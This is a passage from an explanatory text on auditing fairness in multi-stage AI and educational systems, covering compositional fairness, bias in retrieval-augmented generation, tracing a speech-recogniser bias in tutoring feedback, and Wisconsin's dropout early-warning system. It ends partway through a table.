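The first step in a selection process often measures something other than the ability the process is meant to select for. Bower and colleagues give the example of a candidate who could do a job well but has a poor CV because nobody taught them to write one. The same could happen with the mathematics course. Suppose 100 students in each group would do well on it, but only 80 in group A and 40 in group B can write a good application. The screen passes 90% of good applications from each group and rejects all other applications. A test then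 admits 75% of the capable students who reach it, in both groups. Of the original 100 in each group, 54 in group A and 27 in group B get places. Each step satisfies equal opportunity by its own definition of a qualified student, yet a capable student in group B is half as likely to get a place as a capable student in group A.

The auditor can avoid this problem by defining "qualified" once, for the final outcome, and using that definition at every step. A college may lack the data to do this, because it rarely learns how well the students it rejected would have done.

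Conversely, a fair final result can hide unfair steps. In another of Bower and colleagues' examples, 90 majority and 10 minority applicants compete for 20 interviews and two jobs. Minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview, but once interviewed, they have a 4% chance of being hired, compared with 12% for majority applicants. Everyone starts with a 2% chance of being hired, so a test of the final outcome shows no disparity. The disparity after the interview still matters if candidates lose time, money or hope by being interviewed.

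Requiring fairness at every step can reduce precision. In Emelianov and colleagues' experiments, a selection that had to be fair only at the end was up to 1.6 times as precise as one that had to be fair throughout, but it was sometimes very unfair at the intermediate step. Relying on the last step to correct unfairness is also risky, because if only two members of a group pass the first step, the last can select at most two.

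### Fair class placement, fair scoring, unfair results

Group averages aside, similar students can also fare very differently. Dwork and colleagues studied this in systems that first select a cohort, such as a class or a team, and then score its members. They assume a distance D(u, v) between any two people, from 0 for people who deserve identical treatment to 1 for people who may be treated completely differently. The selection is fair if, for any two people u and v:

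|P(u is selected) − P(v is selected)| ≤ D(u, v)

The scoring is fair within a cohort C if, for any two of its members:

|f(C, u) − f(C, v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here f(C, u) is the score, from 0 to 1, that u receives as a member of C. The second condition does not limit how much scores can differ between people in different cohorts.

Suppose a school has 90 students in three classes of 30. It draws one class at random to take an advanced course, so every student has a one in three chance and the selection is fair. Software then scores the students for a scholarship. It gives all 90 students a 1 if class 1 took the course and a 0 if another class did. Classmates always get the same score, so the scoring is fair within each class.

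Suppose Ana in class 1 and Ben in class 2 are equally good students, so D(Ana, Ben) = 0. Although both components have passed their tests, Ana has a one in three chance of a top score and Ben has none. When their own class is chosen, Ana is certain to score 1 and Ben is certain to score 0, the largest difference the scale allows.

Software is unlikely to favour one class openly, but ordinary rules can have a similar effect. Dwork and colleagues describe two teams of five that each promote about one person, with better odds for the better qualified. The table uses their chances, rounded, but treats the teams as classes that each recommend one student for an honours course.

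| Ability in class 1 | Chance of recommendation | Ability in class 2 | Chance of recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35% | 0.8 | 57% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 0.6 | 36% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0.1 | 0% |

The student with an ability of 0.6 in class 2 has a better chance than the student with 0.7 in class 1, only because the competition in class 2 is weaker.

Well-meant placement can disadvantage a whole group. Suppose a school puts its strongest English learners in one class so they can support each other. If each class later nominates one student for a prize, they will compete with each other for a single nomination. The school could instead make each of them the best student in a weaker class, which would help with nominations but hurt them if the prize went to the class with the best average. Dwork and colleagues describe workplace versions of both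 policies. Nobody can say which placement is fair without knowing how the school will use the classes.

### What the designer of a later component must disclose

One response is to design and test the whole chain as a unit, but then any change to the scoring means redesigning the placement. Dwork and colleagues propose making the first component robust to a whole set of later ones. A placement method is α-robust to a set F of scoring rules if, for every rule in F and any two students:

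distance between u's and v's overall outcomes ≤ α × D(u, v)

The number α sets how much slack to allow. The outcomes include not being selected. The distance can be based on average scores or on the whole distribution of possible scores. Comparing only averages would miss the difference between a student who is sure of a score of 0.7 and an equally good student who has a 70% chance of 1 and a 30% chance of 0.

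The designer of the placement method doesn't need the code of the scoring rule. The designer of the scoring rule has to disclose how much a student's classmates may affect the score, in the form of a limit:

δ((C₁, u), (C₂, v)) = the largest possible |f(C₁, u) − f(C₂, v)| for any rule f in F

How far apart could the scores of student u in class C₁ and student v in class C₂ be? Overestimating this gap is safe because it only makes the placement more cautious, but underestimating it is unsafe.

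With this limit, the designer of the placement method can group the classes in which two similar students would receive similar scores. The method must then give those students similar chances of being placed in each group. Dwork and colleagues prove that this condition is enough for robustness and, for some broad sets of scoring rules, necessary.

How demanding this is depends on the later component. If it ignores classmates and always gives similar students similar scores, any fair placement is enough. If instead the score for a place in the class hardly changes when one student is swapped for a similar one, a consistent placement is enough for outcomes measured before anyone knows who is selected. A placement is consistent if, whenever Ana is at least as likely as Ben to be selected overall, she is also at least as likely as Ben to join any given set of classmates. For some sets of scoring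 rules, no placement method is robust.

A school buying a grading tool should therefore ask whether, and how much, a student's score depends on the rest of the class, as it does when a teacher grades on a curve. The supplier must also be bound by its answer, because the proof allows a rule that treats classes differently, but not one that someone chooses after seeing who is in the class. Suppliers may refuse to disclose this. The Barcelona agency could not find out how its search platform matched and ranked candidates, so it had no known limit on how much one candidate's result depended on the others.

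### When component scores are multiplied

Some systems combine scores instead of filtering people. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) examines recommender systems that multiply the scores from several models. Its example ranks four books by the predicted chance of a click multiplied by the predicted rating. A platform that recommends practice exercises could work the same way.

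| | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Each component alone ranks one book from each group in the top two, but the product of the two scores ranks both books by white authors first. The non-white authors' books each have one high score and one low score, and uneven scores give a smaller product than even scores with the same sum.

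Wang and colleagues also prove that fairness can carry over from components to the whole system under certain conditions. Equal exposure in a ranking carries over if the logarithms of each component's scores have the same median in both groups and are distributed symmetrically, and if the sums of these logarithms across components are also symmetric. In a simulation with two independent components, correcting both components reduced the exposure gap from 0.53 to about 0.04, on a scale where 1 means that one group gets all the exposure. When high scores on one component went with low scores on the other in one group, the gap fell only from 0.54 to 0.25.

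The most encouraging evidence comes from a large recommender system in real use, with one model predicting clicks and two predicting user satisfaction. The researchers paired items that users had clicked with unclicked items from a different group and checked how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It did so 74.1% of the time when the clicked item came from group B but only 58.6% when it came from group A, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. The researchers first simulated a repair by adjusting the models' predictions so that their distributions matched across groups. They then retrained the models to reduce the gap, using slightly different data.

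| Component corrected | Gap after adjusting predictions | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| Satisfaction 1 | 0.076 | 0.088 |
| Satisfaction 2 | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| All three | 0.024 | 0.013 |

Correcting any one model was not enough, but correcting all three separately removed most of the gap. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between most of the components' scores. The result is good evidence that teams working separately can make a combined system fairer. But it comes from one system, so an auditor should check the correlations before expecting the same elsewhere.

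The gap also doesn't show which group gained and which lost. In the simulated repair of all three components, accuracy rose from 58.6% to 67.8% for group A but fell from 74.1% to 65.5% for group B, so a good part of the improvement in fairness came from serving group B worse.

### Systems that search before they answer

A chatbot that answers questions from course materials usually has a retriever, which finds relevant documents, and a language model, which writes the answer. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked such systems for examples of famous people and measured gender bias from −1 (always men) to 1 (always women). Llama 8B scored −0.52 without the retriever and −0.62 with it. The larger Llama 70B scored −0.61 without the retriever and −0.56 with it. The same retriever, which scored −0.25 on its own, made one system more biased and the other slightly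 less biased.

The researchers then retrained the retriever into versions with different biases. The version that brought the whole system closest to neutral usually leaned towards women, which offset the language model's lean towards men. An auditor who insisted on a neutral retriever would have rejected that version. For a given language model, the system's bias changed linearly with the retriever's, so a team that measures this relationship can predict the effect of adjusting the retriever.

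Opposite biases can also cancel out across topics. In *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) gave a system questions to which both a named man and a named woman were correct answers. They measured how much more often it chose only the man than only the woman. Averaged over nine topics, the difference was −0.04 percentage points, which looks almost perfectly fair. The average size of the difference per topic, regardless of direction, was 1.75 points, which is still small but more than 40 times as large. The retriever was more likely to find the woman's article on eight of the nine topics, yet the final answers favoured the man on four, so testing the retriever would have been a poor way to predict bias in the answers.

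When language models debate a decision, the bias of the whole system is hard to predict from the bias of each model. In simulations of 20 such systems, *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) found both high and low levels of bias, regardless of how biased the individual models were.

### What to test end to end

The end-to-end test should follow everyone who entered the system, including those who dropped out early, and apply the rule the system uses to combine its components. It should also compare the people who entered with those the system is meant to serve, because comparing candidates within the system cannot reveal that a group is missing. Galdón-Clavell found no candidates aged 55 or over in the Barcelona records, although that age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force.

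A single overall figure can hide disparities. Men and women in Barcelona had statistically indistinguishable results overall, but for jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting rate was 0.786 times men's. In a school, the auditor should break down the final outcome by subgroup and subject, and compare similar students who were in different classes. Where the data allow, the auditor should also compare students who were qualified for the final outcome, regardless of their results in earlier steps.

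An end-to-end test can show that a disparity exists but not which steps to repair. An overall ratio of 0.729 could come from three steps with a ratio of 0.9 each, or from one step with a ratio of 0.729 and two with a ratio of 1. In the first case, fully repairing any one step raises the overall ratio only to 0.81. In the second, repairing the one unequal step removes the whole gap.

Sometimes no single component is at fault. The summer programme's two checks each passed half of each group, so the remedy might be to change the rule that students must pass both. Repairing one component can make the system less fair if its bias was offsetting another's. To locate the cause, the auditor needs the final result, the counts entering and leaving each step, and a record of which checks each student passed.

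## Finding the component where a disparity enters

To find out which component to repair, auditors measure the disparity after each one. They then replace one component's output with a correct version and see how much of the final disparity disappears.

### Log, measure, replace and retest

The auditor first logs each component's version and its output for every person. For a reading tool, the log would hold the recording, the transcript, the words marked as errors, the accuracy rate and the passage the child got next. It also has to include anyone a component dropped, such as a child whose recording failed a quality check.

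With this log, the auditor can measure the gap between groups after each component. The measurements narrow the search but can mislead, because a gap in one component may have no effect on the next. Suppose a recogniser drops "um" more often from one group's speech. Its error rate for that group is higher, but if the matching rule ignores "um", no child's score changes.

To find one component's effect on the final result, the auditor takes a sample from each group, has people produce the correct output for that component, and runs the rest of the chain on it. Suppose teachers listen to recordings from two groups of children and find that both groups read 95% of the words correctly, but the tool reports 94% for one group and 86% for the other. When the auditor replaces the speech recogniser's output with transcripts written by people, the tool reports 95% and 93%. The gap falls from eight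 percentage points to two, so the recogniser accounts for six of them. The other two must come from a later component, such as a matching rule that counts self-corrections as errors.

Human transcribers should work from the recordings without seeing the recogniser's output, which could lead them to accept its mistakes. They should also know the dialects spoken, because a transcriber who mishears a dialect may make the same errors as the recogniser. The test would then wrongly rule out the recogniser as the source of the disparity.

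One component can also hide another's errors. If a rule skips every word the recogniser marks as unclear, better transcripts may change little until someone changes the rule too. When replacing components one at a time leaves much of the gap unexplained, the auditor can try replacing two together.

After a repair, the auditor tests the whole chain again, using people whose data played no part in the repair.

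### Tracing a disparity in feedback on tutoring

*It feels like we're not meeting the criteria* (Ezema, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) applies most of these steps to a system that gives feedback on maths tutoring. An American non-profit provides the tutoring online to groups of two to five ninth-graders, in schools with mostly low-income students. Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribes what the tutor says, and a classifier labels each utterance as one of six "talk moves" or as none. A talk move is a remark that encourages learning, such as asking a student to explain their reasoning or to respond to a classmate's idea. A dashboard shows how often the tutor uses these moves, and a coach uses it to help the tutor improve.

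The researchers had 18,379 utterances from 34 tutors, about 17 hours of speech. Differences in age, gender or background noise could affect transcription, so they matched Black and white tutors' utterances on the tutor's pronouns and graduation year, and on the utterance's length and sound quality. This left 6,286 utterances from each group.

They measured the recogniser's mistakes in two ways:

word error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) ÷ words spoken

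match error rate = (substituted + missing + added words) ÷ (words spoken + added words)

Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase many times. If a tutor says four words and Whisper transcribes them correctly but adds 12 more, the word error rate is 3, while the match error rate is 0.75. A few such cases can distort the average word error rate, so the researchers based their tests on the match error rate, which can't exceed 1.

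| | Black tutors | White tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Match error rate | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Missing words | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Substituted words | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Added words | 0.21 | 0.18 |

All the differences that the researchers tested were statistically significant except the one in added words.

The researchers then tested whether the recogniser, Whisper, had trouble with the sound of Black tutors' speech or with their choice of words. They found 3,042 pairs of short phrases that a Black tutor and a white tutor had both said, cut them out of the recordings and transcribed them again. Even with identical wording, the match error rate was higher for Black tutors (0.46 against 0.41). The gap in missing words came mainly from tutors who use he/him pronouns. In this subgroup, Whisper dropped 21% of Black tutors' words and 15% of white tutors' words. Among tutors who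 use she/her pronouns, the two rates were almost equal.

The evidence about wording is less direct because the researchers could not examine Whisper's knowledge of language separately. Instead, they used GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, to measure how predictable the tutors' sentences were. The Black tutors' sentences were slightly more predictable, which suggests that unusual wording did not cause the errors. Together, the two tests suggest that the errors came from the sound of the speech, so a developer should look for more recordings of Black speakers rather than more text.

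### What human transcripts changed

Experts had read human transcripts and labelled the talk moves in some of the utterances. The researchers matched 7,292 of these utterances, from 13 Black and 13 white tutors, and ran the same classifier on the human and Whisper transcripts. The table shows the share of utterances with a talk move.

| Source of the labels | Black tutors | White tutors | Difference |
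|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27.1% | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Classifier with human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% | 3.3 points |
| Classifier with Whisper transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% | 0.4 points |

According to the experts, Black tutors used talk moves more often than white tutors, although with so few tutors the difference was not quite significant. The working system reported about 25% fewer talk moves than the experts for Black tutors and 15% fewer for white tutors, which nearly erased the difference.

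An auditor who compared only the dashboard's figures would have seen both groups at about 20% and found no disparity. The experts' labels show that Black tutors' lead shrank by 3.4 points, and the human transcripts show that the recogniser accounts for 2.9 of those points and the classifier for 0.5.

The classifier's accuracy changed in a similar way, as measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of true cases found. With human transcripts, the classifier scored 0.66 for Black tutors and 0.64 for white tutors. With Whisper's transcripts, it scored 0.51 for Black tutors and 0.54 for white tutors, so the higher score was now for white tutors.

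The evidence that the recogniser introduced the bias is weaker than these averages suggest. With Whisper's transcripts, the odds that the classifier mislabelled an utterance were 1.50 times as high for Black tutors, a statistically significant difference. With human transcripts they were 1.31 times as high, which was not significant. These odds can disagree with the F1 score because they count every utterance equally, while F1 gives rare talk moves as much weight as common ones. Ezema and colleagues conclude that the recogniser introduced the bias and that the classifier had none of its own. But the two odds ratios are close, and a gap that falls short of significance among 26 tutors may still be real. It would be better to test whether the gap between the groups changed significantly when human transcripts replaced Whisper's. This is easy to do because the same utterances appear in both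 versions.

### Why retraining the recogniser left a gap

The researchers next trained Whisper further on about 8,000 utterances from each group, leaving out the labelled utterances they needed for testing.

| | Black tutors, before | Black tutors, after | White tutors, before | White tutors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Classifier's F1 score | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

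The gap in word error rates between Black and white tutors fell from 0.12 to 0.07. It didn't close partly because the training data contained equal amounts of speech from both groups, and both benefited. Match error rates did not improve significantly more for Black tutors than for white tutors. The training also did little to reduce word substitutions.

After the extra training, the rate of missing words fell from 10.9% to 6.0% for Black tutors and from 8.1% to 4.4% for white tutors. The difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, but Whisper still dropped Black tutors' words about 1.36 times as often as white tutors'.

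The classifier's F1 score improved only for Black tutors. Their odds of having an utterance mislabelled were still 1.39 times those of white tutors, down from 1.50. The ratio had been 1.31 with human transcripts, so even a perfect recogniser might leave most of the gap on this measure. An auditor who runs the replacement test before a repair can estimate the most that the repair could achieve.

The improvement may also be smaller for new tutors. The researchers kept the test utterances out of the training data, but they do not report excluding other utterances by the same tutors, so Whisper may have learned some of those tutors' voices.

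In their other repair, they left Whisper unchanged and retrained the classifier on both human and Whisper transcripts so that it could learn to handle transcription errors. The gap disappeared, mainly because the F1 score for white tutors fell from 0.54 to 0.51, while the score for Black tutors rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

Until someone repairs the system, the researchers want coaches to know that its figures are less accurate for Black tutors. Only the coaches see the feedback, and they use it for training rather than evaluation, which limits the harm. A school that ranked its staff by the same figures would deny Black tutors credit for good teaching.

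Classrooms are difficult for speech software because children talk over each other, often far from the microphone, and many organisations have plenty of recordings but few transcripts. In *Continued Pretraining for Domain Adaptation of Wav2vec2.0 in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2024) had a recogniser learn the general sound of classrooms from most of a collection of 5,235 hours of untranscribed maths lessons, then trained it on about five hours of transcribed ones. Using the untranscribed lessons cut the word error rate by more than 10%.

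Their data also shows how hard it is to explain a gap. They reserved four transcribed lessons for testing, each with a different teacher. Two of the teachers were Black, and one of these two was the only teacher recorded through a distant microphone. If the recogniser did badly on that lesson, nobody could tell whether the voice or the microphone was the cause. Ezema and colleagues avoided this problem by matching utterances on sound quality.

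### A clear gap upstream and an unclear one at the end

Sometimes an auditor finds a significant disparity in an early component but can't confirm one in the final decisions. Subasi and Chudziak (2026) met this problem in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, an audit of MTikGuard, a published system that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. The system transcribes the speech in a clip, reads any text on the screen, joins the two texts and cuts off the result at a fixed length. One model reads the remaining text, another analyses images from the clip, and a last component combines their output into a decision. The researchers rebuilt the system from its published description and tested it on 790 clips, grouped by language.

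A false positive here is a safe clip that the system flags, so only the 200 safe clips count.

| Language detected | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 | 9.86% |
| English | 46 | 4 | 8.70% |
| None | 12 | 2 | 16.67% |

The largest gap, 7.97 percentage points, is between English clips and those with no detected language. It depends on two of the 12 clips in the latter group. If the system had passed one of those two, the group's rate would have been 8.33%, slightly below the English rate. The gap was far from statistically significant (p = 0.59).

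The absence of a significant gap doesn't prove that the decisions are fair either. The researchers estimate that a test with so few clips had only an 11% chance of detecting a real gap of the observed size. For an 80% chance, the false positive rate in the group with no detected language would have had to be about 45% to 50%. These 12 clips can't show whether the decisions are fair or unfair, but an auditor can collect more cases by repeating the test over time.

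The researchers had far more evidence about the component that cuts off the text, because they could measure its effect on every clip rather than only the safe ones. It keeps the first 64 word pieces (the fragments a language model divides text into) in every language, but the median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, while the median English clip kept 76.2%. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests).

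Subasi and Chudziak attribute the difference to how the model splits words into tokens, since Vietnamese needs 6.9% more tokens per character. That can explain only part of the difference, because an English clip that keeps 76.2% of its text would still keep about 71% if the text needed 6.9% more tokens. The Vietnamese clips probably also contained more text, though the researchers found no significant difference in the amount. A higher token limit would help with both problems, whereas better tokenization of Vietnamese would leave part of the gap.

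The audit therefore establishes that the model reads a smaller share of the text in Vietnamese clips, but not that these clips get worse decisions, because the missing text may not matter. Some evidence suggests that it matters little. When the researchers removed all the transcribed speech, or all the on-screen text, no group's error rates changed by more than about two percentage points. But they removed only one kind of text at a time, and the remaining kind may have compensated for the loss.

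The two findings also concern different groups. The significant difference in text is between Vietnamese and English clips, whose false positive rates differ by only 1.2 points. The 7.97-point gap involves clips with no detected language, so the result for Vietnamese can't explain it.

To test whether the text limit affects the decisions, someone would have to retrain the system with a higher limit, run the same clips through it and count the changed decisions in each language. Subasi and Chudziak name this retraining as the next step. An auditor could test a homework assistant that cuts off long messages in a similar way, by raising the limit and checking whether pupils who write in Vietnamese get better answers.

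Another significant result deserves less weight. The researchers could predict a clip's language group far better than chance from the text model's internal numbers, but not from the image model's. Any model that reads both Vietnamese and English has to represent the two differently, so this result is no sign of unfairness.

Subasi and Chudziak recommend testing early components because evidence is most plentiful there. This is sensible advice for finding faults, and some, such as a text limit, can be fixed in an afternoon. But only the system's decision affects the person who uploads a video, so a disparity found in an early component is a reason to run a larger test of the decisions but does not replace that test.

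### Tracing bias through retrieved documents

An auditor can easily replace the documents that a chatbot retrieves before it answers. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) did this with four freely available language models in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Each question had two equally acceptable answers. One question was about a philosopher whose work had an impact, and its options were Plato and Susanne Langer. Others included a liberal and a conservative view of a topic. They scored gender bias from −1 (always the man) to 1 (always the woman), and political bias from −1 (always liberal) to 1 (always conservative).

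The table shows their scores for each part of a system built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Political bias | Gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Document collection | 0 | −0.49 |
| First document retrieved | −0.12 | −0.80 |
| Llama without documents | −0.72 | −0.07 |
| Llama with one document | −0.30 | −0.80 |
| Llama with five documents | −0.25 | −0.66 |

Most of the bias on political questions came from the language model, and the documents reduced it. The language model by itself was almost neutral on gender, but the documents made it strongly favour men. An auditor who traced only the political bias would repair the wrong component to fix the gender bias.

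The scores need to be read with the refusal rates. Another model, Mistral 7B, had a gender bias score of 0 without documents because it refused every question. Given one document, it answered nearly all of them and scored −0.78.

Zhao and colleagues then varied the mix of documents at each position in the list and found that a simple formula often described the result:

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L

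R is the bias of the answers, and E₁ is the bias of the documents in first place, averaged over all the questions. The weight w₁ measures how strongly documents in that place influence the model, and L is the bias that remains when the documents are balanced. The formula predicted the effect of new document mixes well in 17 of 24 combinations of language model, type of bias and number of documents. It did worst for Gemma 2 9B on gender questions with five documents, and that model refused about half of such questions in ordinary use. Llama relied most on the documents at the top of the list, while Qwen 2.5 7B gave more weight to later ones on gender questions.

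Under this formula, balanced documents can still produce biased answers. Suppose a system uses two documents, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and L is −0.3. If the documents are balanced in both places, the answers still have a bias of −0.3. The system could remove this bias by keeping the second place balanced and raising E₁ to 0.6, which means choosing the first document from the disfavoured side 80% of the time. If L were −0.8, even taking every document from that side would leave a bias of −0.1, because the two weights sum to only 0.7.

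The researchers used the formula to choose relevant documents that should keep the bias within 0.1 of zero. With five documents, Qwen's political bias went from −0.42 to −0.04, and Llama's gender bias went from −0.66 to −0.13. Gemma's political bias hardly changed (−0.135 to −0.13). Choosing different documents can therefore reduce the bias of some language models but not others.

The correction balances the answers by making the documents lean the other way. If students can open those documents, the auditor should also check them as an outcome.

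### Is correcting the reranker enough?

Many retrieval systems include a reranker, which reorders the documents the search has found and passes the best few to the language model. Park and colleagues argue that correcting the reranker alone can be enough. Retraining the language model is expensive, and changing the search could make it miss relevant documents.

Each question had a man and a woman as correct answers. For each question, they gave the language model one document at a time, asked for five answers, and counted how many named only the man or only the woman. They then trained a separate version of the reranker for each of the nine topics to prefer documents that led the model towards whichever gender the system had underrepresented on that topic.

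On the test questions, the average difference per topic fell from 1.69 to 0.83 percentage points, while accuracy stayed at about 55%. On a separate dataset, the difference fell by 40%. Training a single reranker for all nine topics raised the average difference slightly, to 1.75 points, because some topics favoured men and others women. Pushing every topic in the same direction was even worse for some topics, such as actors and filmmakers, where the lean towards men grew from 2.1 to 5.0 points.

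The correction helped, but it left about half the disparity in place, and its effect depends on the language model that comes after it. The uncorrected system favoured men on actors and filmmakers by 2.1 points with Llama 3 8B, but favoured women by 1.8 points with the larger Llama 3 70B. A reranker trained to offset the smaller model's bias would therefore increase the larger model's bias towards women. A school that relies on such a correction has to trace the bias again whenever its supplier changes the language model.

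### Why people misdiagnose the cause

Without measurements, even trained people find it hard to say where a disparity comes from. Black and colleagues tested this in a graduate course with 37 students who had all studied machine learning. After a 45-minute lecture on how each stage of development can cause harm, the students formed teams. Each team chose a field, such as lending or child welfare, and had 30 minutes to discuss a prediction task, a harm, its likely causes and possible remedies.

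Many of the causes the teams proposed could not have produced the harm. To explain why a risk tool harmed Black communities, the child welfare team pointed out that it recorded race only as White, Black or Other. Those categories might hide differences within "Other", but Black families had their own category. Several teams blamed "biased data" and proposed collecting more, without saying what was wrong with the data or what to collect. A team working on online exam supervision suggested telling students which behaviour triggers a cheating flag. That might help students avoid a flag, but it wouldn't correct software that misclassifies their behaviour.

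The exercise was small and had no comparison group. It shows that a lecture and a list of possible causes are a poor substitute for tracing, but not that the students would fail at tracing, since they had no logs or data to examine.

Published research helps practitioners more with some stages of development than with others. Black and colleagues searched the literature, mostly from 2018 to 2022, and found about 300 papers on how a specific stage affects fairness. Most were about training the model, especially ways to correct it. Far fewer covered whether to build a system at all, how to define its task, how to monitor it in use, or how choices at different stages affect each other. Black and colleagues also found no tool that helps developers see how data preparation affects bias, although mlinspect, which does part of that job, had come out in 2021. A team that relies on this literature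 may therefore adjust the model even when the fault is in another component, such as a word list.

The investigation of the lender Upstart shows what a search at one stage can miss. Civil rights advocates were concerned that its model used educational information, such as an applicant's college. The investigators ruled out methods that use race inside the model because these could break American lending law. Instead, they trained models on many combinations of inputs and compared the racial disparity of each. They found a less discriminatory model that was somewhat less accurate. The law firm considered the loss acceptable, but there is no settled rule for how much accuracy a lender must give up.

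Black and colleagues think that tools for examining every stage might have found a better model faster. Nobody tried this at Upstart, so it remains a conjecture. Tracing a disparity this way has a legal advantage, because it uses race only to measure each component's effect and never as an input to a decision. It would also have tested whether the disparity came from the inputs, the outcome the model predicted, or the records it learned from, which the search left open.

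### When repairs interfere

When an audit finds several faults, the developer can't assume that the benefits of fixing them all at once will add up. *Cascaded Debiasing* (Ghai, Mishra and Mueller, 2022) studied the combined effect of fixes at different stages of model development, which can alter the training data, the way the model learns or its finished predictions. Ghai's dissertation, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*, describes the experiments, which covered nine single fixes and 50 combinations. On a standard dataset about adults' incomes, the difference in accuracy between groups was in several cases larger with more fixes than with fewer. These cases don't show that combining fixes usually makes disparities worse.

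In a hypothetical example, a college's model identifies 80% of struggling students in group A and 60% in group B. One team collects better records for group B and retrains the model, raising group B's figure to 78%. Meanwhile, another team, working from the old audit, lowers the cut-off for group B. With the original model, that would have raised group B's figure from 60% to 80%, but with the retrained model it raises the figure from 78% to 92%. Either change alone would have closed or nearly closed the gap, but with both, the model misses 20% of struggling students in group A and 8% in group B. The lower cut-off probably also causes more false alarms in group B.

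It is safer to make one repair, retest the whole chain, and then decide whether another is necessary. The order of repairs matters when one component learns from another's output. Ezema and colleagues did not report testing their two repairs together. If they had retrained the classifier on the original Whisper's transcripts and then installed the improved Whisper, the classifier would have learned to compensate for mistakes that the new version no longer makes. A team that wants both repairs should improve the recogniser first, transcribe the recordings again, and retrain the classifier on the new transcripts.

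## Checking the system in use

A system's effect on students depends on how people use it, even after a team has repaired every component. Several experts told Fenu and colleagues that fairness should be a property of the service students receive, not only of the model. To check the service, an auditor has to record what a test of the model leaves out and talk to the people involved.

| What a model test leaves out | What to log | Whom to observe or interview |
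|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs set by administrators | Each cut-off, its date, and how many students from each group fall on either side | The administrators who chose it |
| Exemptions | Each exempt student, the reason, and the result with and without the exemption | Staff who apply the exemption, and students who narrowly missed it |
| Labels on the screen | The exact words, numbers and colours that users saw | Teachers, as they explain what a report means to them |
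| Following or overriding advice | The system's advice, the teacher's decision and the student's group | Teachers who often override the system, and teachers who never do |
| Access | Logins and downloads by school, and students without a device or account | Staff at schools that never log in |
| Help after a flag | Each offer of help, who took it up, and for how long | Flagged students, their families and their counsellors |

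Logs record what people did but rarely why. A teacher who dismisses a flag may know that the student missed school because of an operation, or may expect little of students from the student's neighbourhood. Interviewing the teacher can help to establish the reason.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. Its models used more than 40 facts about each student and school, including race, family income, test scores, attendance and suspensions. High school counsellors used the estimates to decide which new students to look at first. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using records of about 215,000 students.

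The department turned the scores into labels using a cut-off of 0.785 and a margin of error of about 0.03. It chose the cut-off to balance the number of students in each category. A score below roughly 0.755 meant high risk, a score above roughly 0.815 meant low risk, and anything between meant moderate risk. About 11% of students got the high-risk label each year.

The labels sorted students well. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. But a teacher who took "high risk" to mean that a student would probably drop out would have been wrong about more than two-thirds of the students with that label. The score beside the label was also easy to misread, because a high number on this dropout dashboard meant a low risk. According to Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System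 (DEWS) Dashboards*, the score ran from 0 to 100 and gave the likelihood of graduating.

The scores were less accurate for white students, which put non-white students at a disadvantage. Among students who had an 80% chance of graduating, white students had scores of about 0.35 and non-white students about 0.6. Both scores were too low, but the white students' were lower, so a counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached them first. The same error affected the labels. Of two students with the same score, the non-white student was less likely to graduate, so some non-white students just above the cut-off were at greater risk than white students just below it.

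Non-white students may also have had more false alarms. If more students in a group are at risk, more of the group's scores usually fall below the cut-off, including scores of students who go on to graduate. Comparing scores with graduation rates can't show whether this happened, so the auditor also needs each group's false positive rate at the actual cut-off.

### Did the label help students graduate?

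PBS Wisconsin quoted the department's defence that it made predictions "in order to change course in the present" by directing support to students who needed it. On that view, a high-risk label should make a student more likely to graduate.

Perdomo and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and below a cut-off. After the system added the margin of error, a student with 0.784 was labelled high-risk and one with 0.786 moderate-risk, although the two were otherwise much alike. If the label brought useful help, the graduation rate should jump at the cut-off. The table covers students within 0.01 of the cut-off.

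| Students near the line | Number | Estimated effect of the high-risk label on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Non-white | 1,086 | +1.8 points | −7.0 to 10.7 |
| Eligible for free or cheaper school lunches | 1,476 | +2.8 points | −5.0 to 10.6 |
| Girls | 782 | −0.1 points | −10.0 to 10.0 |

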